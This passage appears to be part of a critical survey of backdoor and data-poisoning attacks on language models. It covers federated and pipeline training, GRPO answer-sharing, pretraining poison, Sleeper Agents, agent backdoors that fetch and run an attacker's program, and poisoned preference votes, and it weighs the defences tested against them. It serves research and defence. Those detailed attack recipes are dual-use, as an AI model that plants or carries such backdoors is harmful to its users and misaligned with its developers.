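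In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Krum and FreqFed, the filter based on frequencies, kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected, and reduced accuracy by one or two percentage points. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before taking a median, did not prevent the backdoor. All three failed when most clients were affected, as expected, since they rely on a clean majority. This failure matters because poison in a popular public dataset could easily reach most clients, but it is narrower than the abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective against this threat". The clients also had similar data, which made filtering easier.

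### Attackers who agree too closely

Work on malicious clients in this setting began with attacks on safety training. Ye, Chai and colleagues reported in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) that clients training on automatically generated harmful examples could cut a model's rate of safe answers by as much as 70%. Existing federated defences recovered at most four percentage points, while fine-tuning the finished model on safe examples recovered up to 69 points.

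Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, propose a defence that treats close agreement between clients as a warning sign. FoolsGold rests on the same idea, though they did not compare the two. Their server calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of adapter updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers:

- its number of links (degree);
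- how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients (betweenness);
- how near it is to everyone else in the network (closeness).

Clients whose three numbers place them outside a cluster containing more than half of the clients get zero weight in the average.

Chen and colleagues give two examples with six honest and four malicious clients. In the first, the honest clients are all linked to each other, so they have five links each, while the malicious clients have three each. In the second, the malicious clients still have three links each, but the honest clients have none because their updates differ so much. All six honest clients then have the same description, (0, 0, 0), and form a perfect cluster. If a filter clustered the updates themselves, the attackers would form a tight group surrounded by scattered honest clients.

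Chen and colleagues tested the method on three models of about seven billion parameters, with ten clients, four of them malicious. The malicious clients poisoned half of their data and slightly enlarged their updates. The next table shows detection on Llama 2 when the attacker wanted the model to give insulting answers, averaged over five kinds of trigger. The paper reports an average detection rate of 16% for FLAME, but the five results it lists average 19%.

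| Method | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 19% | 50% |
| FreqFed | 23% | 52% |
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% |

FLAME and FreqFed did worse than random rejection. These rates imply that the two defenses raised the attackers' share of the average from 40% to about 52%. Zhao and colleagues had found that FreqFed worked well with up to 40% of clients affected, but the honest clients in their test had similar data and could form the dense cluster that FreqFed relies on. Here the honest updates were more scattered, and the attackers formed the densest group.

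Attack success rates on the finished Llama 2 model, again averaged over the five kinds of trigger, varied with the attacker's aim.

| Attacker's aim | Plain average, no trigger | Plain average, trigger | FLAME, trigger | FreqFed, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting answers | 1% | 68% | 74% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0% | 61% | 59% | 60% | 0% | 7% |
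| Answers to harmful requests | 44% | 47% | 46% | 46% | 0% | 7% |
| Wrong labels for film reviews | 45% | 72% | 76% | 68% | 40% | 41% |

The last row appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' claim of success rates below 10% with FedGraph because the model gives the target label 40% of the time even without the trigger, which adds only one point. In the row above, the model trained with plain averaging answered harmful requests almost as often without the trigger as with it. Most of this effect is a general loss of safety training, like the one Ye and colleagues described, and only a small part is due to a backdoor.

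Some of the figures for the rival methods deserve less weight. In the refusal tests on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, FLAME's success rates are 1.4 to 2.6 points below those of plain averaging for every trigger type. Each rate comes from about 100 prompts, and results from separate training runs would normally vary far more. The perplexity figures for ordinary language are also strange. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and a model guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would score 32,000. Chen and colleagues report about 256,000 for plain averaging and 353 for FedGraph. Either the attacks ruined the undefended model, in which case users would have noticed, or the measurement went wrong.

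FedGraph also depends on there being several attackers. With one malicious client in ten, it caught only 30% to 40% of malicious updates and rejected 8% to 14% of honest ones. This can happen when the honest clients have no links, as in the second example above. A lone attacker has none either, so its description is identical to theirs. Chen and colleagues point out that a lone attacker achieved only about 10% success without a defence. But with three attackers, FedGraph caught just 17% of the malicious updates for one kind of trigger, so the trigger succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging. Chen and colleagues did not test attackers that deliberately make their updates differ from one another.

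They also tried simpler defenses against the insulting answers. The geometric median left attack success rates between 47% and 91%, which is unsurprising because its theoretical guarantee is weak when 40% of clients are dishonest. Adding enough random noise reduced every rate to zero, but the model then wrote nonsense.

### Shared prompts

In prompt-based federated tuning, clients exchange even less than an adapter. They train and average only prompts, the short vectors added to a frozen model's text input. *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacked this method in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. The malicious clients trained the shared prompt and a faint image pattern together so that CLIP would match any picture containing the pattern with the attacker's chosen label.

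Across eight image datasets and two versions of CLIP, the attack succeeded between 63% and 97% of the time when clients had similar data, and between 32% and 99.5% when their data differed. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points with similar data. The loss with differing data is unclear because some of the clean accuracies seem to be listed under the wrong dataset. The backdoor was usually established within the first 10 to 20 of the 100 rounds, and the success rate often approached 100% once more than a fifth of the clients were malicious.

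It is uncertain how much of this success comes from the poisoned prompt. The attackers optimised the image pattern against a frozen model that they knew, which is also how one makes an adversarial example. Their main results don't include the finished pattern's success rate with a cleanly trained prompt, a control that the attack on prompt-based continual learners showed to be essential.

### When the server is dishonest

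A dishonest server can train a backdoor into the final model just before release, but it has no training data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the server could obtain substitute data from the clients' updates. In the paper's scenario, the company hosting the server secretly works with a clinic, and the model recommends that clinic whenever a patient asks where to get treatment.

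A client's updates contain traces of the words it trained on. In this attack, the server recovers a set of likely words, without their order, and a second language model turns the words into plausible questions and answers. The server then fine-tunes the finished model on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned versions of these. On medical questions with four clients and Llama-3.1-8B, the source of the poisoned text made a large difference. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers out of ten.

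| Source of the server's training text | Attack success rate | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.7 |
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.7 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.8 |
| Reconstructed from the clients' updates | 95% | 7.0 to 7.4 |
| The clients' real data | 95% | 7.5 |

An attacker who invented text without any information from the clients therefore got a working backdoor but a visibly worse model. Using text reconstructed from the clients' updates avoided most of that damage. Zhu and colleagues describe their success rate as nearly 100%, which fits most of the results for Llama. On Qwen3-8B with all parameters trained, the rate was between 75% and 85% for three of the four datasets. The server needed to reconstruct text from only about 5% of the updates. In one run where it used 20%, the attack added about an hour and a half of computing.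 Users who phrased the question differently still received the advertisement 84% to 92% of the time.

Small adapters may offer some protection because an adapter of rank $r$ reveals at most $r$ independent directions of the gradient, which limits what the server can recover. Zhu and colleagues mainly used ranks of 512 and 1,024, and at 512 the success rate on Llama fell to between 72% and 75%. They found ranks of 256 or less hard to train in their setting, but Zhao and colleagues used rank 4 and Chen and colleagues rank 32. The main results of Zhu and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about adapters of the size other researchers use.

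Clients could also add noise to their updates. The largest amount that still allowed stable training lowered the quality score from 7.7 to 3.7 and made the reconstructed text less faithful, but the server's attack, which taught the model to advertise, still succeeded 100% of the time. Combining the noise with secure aggregation did not stop the attack either.

A more promising approach would be for clients to verify that the server released the average of their models. Zhu and colleagues describe their server as following the protocol, but its last step replaces that average with a different model, which this check would detect. A client can't do the check alone because it doesn't know the other clients' updates, so the server would have to supply some form of proof.

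### One stage of a model

In federated training, each client trains a copy of the same model or adapter. Pipeline parallelism instead divides one model's layers among several machines, each of which passes its intermediate results to the next. This lets strangers train a model too large for any one of their computers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a one-billion-parameter model into four stages and gave an attacker control of the second. The attacker could not see the model's input or output text, or change the training data.

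The attacker knew the original model, since participants in such a system need access to it. Before the shared training began, the attacker prepared an altered version of its own four layers that made the model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. During training on financial conversations, it gradually added the alteration to its layers. The loss on held-out data hardly changed, so the other participants would have had no obvious sign of an attack.

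When harmful requests included the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. A model trained without an attack also gave unsafe answers to about 20% of harmful requests, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 74 of the 94 percentage points of unsafe answers. After the researchers trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time.

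This result depended on inserting the alteration gradually. When the attacker added all of it at the start, the same safety training erased it. Backdoors planted gradually also lasted longer in the federated image experiments by Lian and colleagues.

Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence. Detectors that compare clients' updates have nothing to compare when only one machine holds each stage. If several machines held copies of the same stage, the system could compare their changes, and an honest majority would expose the attacker. Another machine could also repeat a random sample of the training steps, much as the owner does in the community training scheme of Seddik and colleagues. Either check would add to the computing costs that the system is meant to reduce. The experiment covers one small model and one dataset, and it does not show how much control an attacker would have with one of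 forty stages.

### Learning from strangers' answers

Reinforcement learning lets participants exchange even less. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Several machines can generate the attempts and share them as plain text, then each trains its own copy of the model, so a detector has no updates to inspect. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that a malicious participant can poison the other machines' models by sharing text alone.

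The weakness lies in how the training assigns credit. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method they studied, each answer to a question receives a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. The training compares it with the other answers in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ applies to every word of the answer, so if an attacker inserts a false statement into a solution that still ends with the right number, training reinforces the statement along with the solution.

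Suppose a fraction $f$ of a group's answers are poisoned but correct, and all the others are wrong. The advantage of each poisoned answer is $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, and their combined pull is

$$f\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

This is largest, at 0.5, when half of the answers are poisoned. When one fifth are poisoned, it is 0.4, so the attacker loses only 20% of the maximum effect. If every answer is correct, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the group. Poison therefore has the most influence early in training, when honest answers are often wrong.

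Blagoev and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on four machines, one of them controlled by an attacker, and repeated each experiment five times. In the horizontal arrangement, all machines answer the same questions, so the attacker contributes a quarter of each group of answers. In the vertical arrangement, each machine answers its own questions, so the attacker supplies every answer in some groups. They tried four kinds of poisoning within 100 steps of training and compared two defences.

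| What the attacker taught | Effect without a defence | Word-probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in every solution | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Use of the attacker's software library | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That two and two make five | About 90% of relevant sums | Missed it | Stopped it only after about 50 steps |
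| Needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Missed it | Missed it |

Most of these attacks need no trigger, since the model behaves badly on all its tasks. The false sum comes closest to a backdoor because it appears only in certain questions. It also depended least on the number of malicious machines. In the vertical arrangement, its success hardly fell as the attacker's share shrank, whereas the horizontal attack with the irrelevant phrase failed when that share was very low.

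The word-probability check relies on every machine having the same model. Before training on an answer, a machine checks that each word fragment was among the 50 that its own model ranked most likely at that point. An unrelated phrase fails this test, but "five" is apparently in a small model's top 50 after "two and two make", and the attacker's long answers pass because the shared model generated them. Blagoev and colleagues did not build a much stronger version, in which machines would reproduce each other's calculations exactly, including the random choices, so that any invented answer would fail.

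Their other defence works even when the machines have different models. A separate language model with 14 billion parameters, the judge, critiques each answer step by step and sets the answer's reward to zero if it finds anything false or irrelevant. The researchers measured how often judges of different sizes accepted poisoned and honest answers.

| Judge | Accepted false sums | Accepted irrelevant phrases | Accepted honest solutions |
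|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7% | 38% | 83% |
| 14 billion | 1.5% | 4% | 75% |
| 14 billion, without written criticism | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The chosen judge rejected a quarter of the honest solutions, discarding a lot of useful training material. A larger judge was not better in every respect, because it often focused on the mathematics and ignored irrelevant phrases.

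False sums spread for 50 steps even though the judge accepted only 1.5% of them. If all 12 answers in one of the attacker's groups are poisoned and the judge's decisions are independent, at least one answer gets through about 17% of the time. The only answer accepted in a group of 12 has an advantage of 3.3, so training reinforces it strongly. The judge also scores honest machines' answers. Once their models begin to repeat the false sum, those answers lose their reward too, which probably explains why the models later unlearned it.

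Two defences that needed fewer resources failed. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour slowed honest learning and barely affected the attack. Using the trained model as its own judge worked no better, because it soon accepted everything. Its training rewarded correct solutions but never the detection of malicious ones.

Withholding the correct answers from participants didn't help either, because the attacker could solve each question several times and use the most common result. For long answers, Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task, although it would also cut off honest solutions that exceed it. They leave adaptive attacks on the judge to future work, including text written to make it approve a poisoned answer.

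## Experiments on language models trained in successive stages

Even when one company trains a language model, the data come from many people. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, which contractors often write. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people preferred. After release, users may fine-tune it again for their own purposes. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the sequence is a form of continual training, and the effect of data poisoned at an early stage must persist through the later stages to reach the final model.

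### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe an attack on pretraining by the share of the data the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, regardless of the training set's size.

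The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

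The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. This does little harm, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests becomes visible only after the model has learned to refuse them. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

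"Near-constant" is a fair description, but it is based on only three quantities of poison. The threshold was between 100 and 250 documents for every training set, so it could have grown by up to 2.5 times while the sets grew about 43-fold, which would still be far less than proportional growth.

Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they trained on only poisoned examples for a few steps, starting from three different points in Pythia's original training. Four batches were enough each time, even though the model had seen four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first.

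The model needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them fell within the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. Optimisers such as Adam could produce this effect because they limit how far a single step can move a weight, even if the batch is full of poisoned examples.

### The number depends on the attack

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more, and cutting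 it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Almost all the clean data added in the Llama experiments was ordinary instructions. The clean examples most like the poison were refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and there were always as many of these as poisoned examples. The experiments therefore show that an attacker need not worry about unrelated data diluting the poison, but they are weaker evidence about datasets with many more refusals.

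Later studies found very different thresholds. The attack in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) worked with 20 to 50 poisoned examples, which taught a model only to begin its answer to a harmful request with a word of agreement. The attack in *SilentCall*, which produced hidden tool calls, needed at least 750.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Size of the training set | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
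| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 to 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Agreement to harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | 20 to 50 |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool calls | About 800 to 6,400 examples | 750 to 1,000 |

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may thus stay nearly constant as the clean data grow, but it differs between attacks. The choice of examples also matters, even when the model, behaviour, trigger and number of examples are fixed. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) drew different sets of poisoned examples from the same pool to attack Llama-3-8B, and the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. An experiment that draws one random set could easily underestimate what a careful attacker would achieve.

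### When clean data help the attacker

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

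More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all were. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small handwritten-digit classifier with ordinary mislabelled examples, so the pattern does not depend on the odd way number lists can carry a hidden trait.

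They explain it with a regression model. In a simplified version, a linear model predicts the attacker's behaviour from two features. The task feature is 3 when the model is continuing a list of numbers and 0 otherwise, and the trigger feature is 1 or 0. Every poisoned example has both features, so any weights $a$ and $b$ that satisfy

$$3a + b = 1$$

fit the poisoned data. Regularisation prefers the smallest weights, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. In an ordinary conversation with the trigger, the score is then only 0.1. Clean lists without the trigger must score 0, which pushes $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1, and now the trigger alone gives the full score.

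The clean data therefore have to resemble the poison. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor without fully removing it. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. In a test with another trait, cutting them from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same lowered the success rate from 77% to 8%. In practice, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding the batch to clean data of the same kind.

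### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate began near 100% and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches. They tested only three cases and drew no general rule from them. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 later examples brought the success rate close to zero. Poison placed at the end worked well if there was enough of it and the learning rate stayed constant, but mostly failed if the learning rate fell steadily. Wang and Chaudhuri found much the same for simple learners on a data stream.

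Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero on Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the new examples taught the exact opposite of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would include such examples only by luck, or because ordinary safety training already opposes the behaviour.

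That distinction may explain an earlier result. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to seven billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues, a gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning and preference training, while backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests mostly did not. This may be because safety training includes many harmful requests and very little gibberish.

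In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a deliberately planted backdoor. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave under a trigger, for example by inserting vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models. Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors, so the study shows how persistent a backdoor can be rather than how easily an outsider could plant one. Researchers have since used the models to test detectors.

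### A harmful action planted in pretraining

None of this showed that an outsider could plant something dangerous in pretraining and have it survive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against reading too much into the 250-document result, because producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data and the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

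Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

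They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document: sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the attack, and ordinary-looking technical texts that stated the rule as a fact. The next table shows results after all the clean training. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

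| Model | File path, stated as fact | Rare string, stated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13% | 2% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 10.5% |

Sample conversations were much less effective, with rates of 3% and 0% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training on conversations overwrites a learned pattern of response but not a learned "fact". With the file-path trigger, the largest model's rate hardly changed between the end of supervised fine-tuning (92%) and the end of reinforcement learning. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

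Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would. An agent with an 8% chance of running the command on each attempt would score 93% by this measure. But Hu and colleagues reasonably argue that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and one success could be enough for the attacker.

The experiment only partly supports the claim that a small, constant number of poisoned documents is enough. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share. At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents. In single runs with the rare string on the largest model, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time with 2,500 documents, compared with 20% for the full amount. Those 2,500 short documents contained about as many tokens as the 250 that reliably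 produced gibberish. Implanting a harmful action that survives further training thus seems to take far more poison than producing gibberish, though a single run at such low rates is weak evidence. The increase with model size is more worrying, since companies deploy models much larger than four billion parameters.

Both teams put their poison straight into the training set, so it did not pass through the filters that developers use to discard much of what they collect from the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), published poisoning attacks passed through reproductions of several filtering systems at rates close to those of comparable clean text, although pages of random tokens might seem easy to filter out. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could reach pretraining data through public comment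 sections, and they offer a method for estimating how much of the poison would survive collection and filtering.

### Tying a backdoor to a useful skill

Users who download a model and fine-tune it add another training stage. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied an attacker who controls the model before release and has no influence afterwards. Their attack, P-Trojan, uses a trigger selected to make learning the backdoor resemble learning a useful task.

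Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean task and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on the backdoor. A small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data moves the parameters by $-\eta g_c$, which changes the backdoor's loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c = -\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert \cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. If both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a cosine of −0.5 raises the backdoor's loss by 0.05, so clean training erodes the backdoor. A cosine of 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.06, and clean training strengthens it.

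Cui and colleagues extend this to a whole round of fine-tuning. If the clean task's loss does not rise and the parameters move by at most $\Delta$, then

$$L_b(\theta+\delta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - c\,\Delta\,G\cos\phi$$

Here $\theta$ is the released model and $\delta$ is the change made by fine-tuning. $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, $\beta$ describes how sharply the loss can change, and $c$ is a positive constant. The last term outweighs the one before it as long as $\Delta$ is below $2cG\cos\phi/\beta$. Tripling the cosine therefore triples how far the user can move the parameters before the guarantee stops holding. Cui and colleagues conclude that the backdoor's loss cannot rise when the gradients are perfectly aligned, but the bound shows this only for small enough updates.

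They tested the attack on three small models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger made each model refuse to answer. The imagined user fine-tuned each model first on clean film reviews, then on programming and mathematics mixed with some clean reviews. The table shows the attack success rate at release and after each stage of fine-tuning.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
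|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger of rare tokens | 100% → 70% → under 30% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger optimised only to work at release | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct edit of the parameters | 69% → 48% → 51% | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Cui and colleagues summarise the older methods as losing 50% to 70% of their effect, but the losses in their results range from zero, for some direct edits, to 100%. P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its effect in every case, though it may have reduced the model's quality. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the poisoned model ended with 41% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 59% for a model that had no backdoor.

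The measured gradients fit the theory only roughly. On the smallest model, the cosine was 0.6 for P-Trojan and 0.2 for the ordinary trigger. Since 0.2 is positive, clean training on reviews should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor slightly, but its success rate fell by 30 points. Gradients change during training, so their alignment at release can't fully determine later behavior. Cui and colleagues also measured the gradients at the output of the network's last layer instead of over all the parameters.

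Methods that reduce forgetting also helped preserve the backdoor, as they did in several experiments on image models. When the user trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming and mathematics without any film reviews, accuracy on reviews fell to 81% and the attack success rate fell to 67%. With clean reviews mixed in, accuracy was 88% and the attack success rate was 100%. Freezing part of the network also preserved both accuracy on reviews and the backdoor, but left the model much worse at programming. P-Trojan ties the backdoor to the skill of classifying reviews, so methods that preserve the skill also preserve the backdoor. A user who lets the model forget the skill gets some protection but loses a skill they probably wanted.

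A detector that examines the network's internal activity caught 99% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand contained the trigger, only about one in a hundred flagged inputs would contain it.

### Poison at two stages

An attacker might also poison more than one stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested this on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. During supervised fine-tuning, the attacker replaced refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers in examples containing the trigger. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then reduced the rate almost to zero.

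There are two common kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair and lowers that of the other. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses an algorithm called PPO to reinforce the language model's own answers that the reward model scores highly. In both cases the attacker swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs that contained the trigger.

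With DPO, the two doses of poison reinforced each other. The following results are for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B.

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 93% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%. But the percentages refer to two different datasets, so the split attack doesn't necessarily use the same number of examples as the attack on preferences alone. The more reliable finding is that a small amount of early poison made the later attack easier, even after clean DPO appeared to remove the poison. Clean training had evidently only suppressed the backdoor.

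With PPO, neither dose did much by itself, even when 5% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models, while Qwen3 1.7B resisted it completely. The way PPO learns offers a likely explanation. It can reinforce only answers that the model actually writes. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ and a refusal otherwise, the push towards the harmful answer is proportional to

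$$p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.001$ this is 0.001, and at $p = 0.2$ it is 0.16, or 160 times as large. A poisoned reward model has almost nothing to reward if the language model always refuses, but poisoned fine-tuning makes harmful answers common enough to be rewarded. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an earlier study in which a poisoned reward model selected the best of several answers for further training, also found a threshold. Every attack failed when the poisoning of the reward model and the initial language model was below a certain strength.

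These results come from a single attacker who uses the same trigger at both stages, although the paper presents them as collaboration between separate attackers who each look harmless alone. When Sanderson and colleagues gave two attackers different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the later attacker's effect prevailed when both triggers were present. At least in this test, then, unrelated attackers would not help each other by accident. The order of stages also matters. A clean round of DPO between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the early backdoor so thoroughly that poisoned rewards could no longer revive it.

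### Votes from ordinary users

In most experiments on preference data, the attacker writes training examples directly. *PoisonBench* (2024), for instance, altered 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another. A chatbot user has much less power, because they can only ask questions and vote on the model's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether such a user could still teach the model something false.

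The obstacle is the same as with PPO. A user can't vote for a falsehood that the model never produces, and training changes little if the model already produces it every time. The attacker therefore asks questions that make the model choose roughly at random between a true and a false answer, and votes for the false one. This puts $p$ near one half, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. The attack depends on the model repeating the falsehood later, when someone asks about the subject in the normal way.

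Hillel and colleagues first let the attacker write the poisoned examples directly, to find the upper limit of what preference training could change. They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 items of feedback, including 200 poisoned ones about things such as an animal that doesn't exist. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave false information in 93% of open answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Hillel and colleagues report that an attacker limited to questions and votes could also plant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits with a few hundred interactions.

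These attacks use no secret trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject gets the false answer. This makes the attacks easier to discover than a backdoor and lets other users vote against the false answers, at least on subjects they ask about. The poisoned share here was 10%, whereas 200 votes among a million would be 0.02%. The results on documents and written examples suggest that an attack might still work at the smaller share, but those experiments did not use votes.

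## Tests of detectors that examine the finished model or its data

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server's operator, and a company that downloads a model never sees any updates, but the operator and the company can both examine the finished model. In continual training, the developer often holds the training data and can examine that too, but the operator of a federated server cannot.

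### Odd examples within a label

The early detectors in this family looked for poisoned examples in the training data of image classifiers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the idea that a poisoned network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of that sign's own features, and gives a stop sign with the attacker's sticker the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign plus the sticker.

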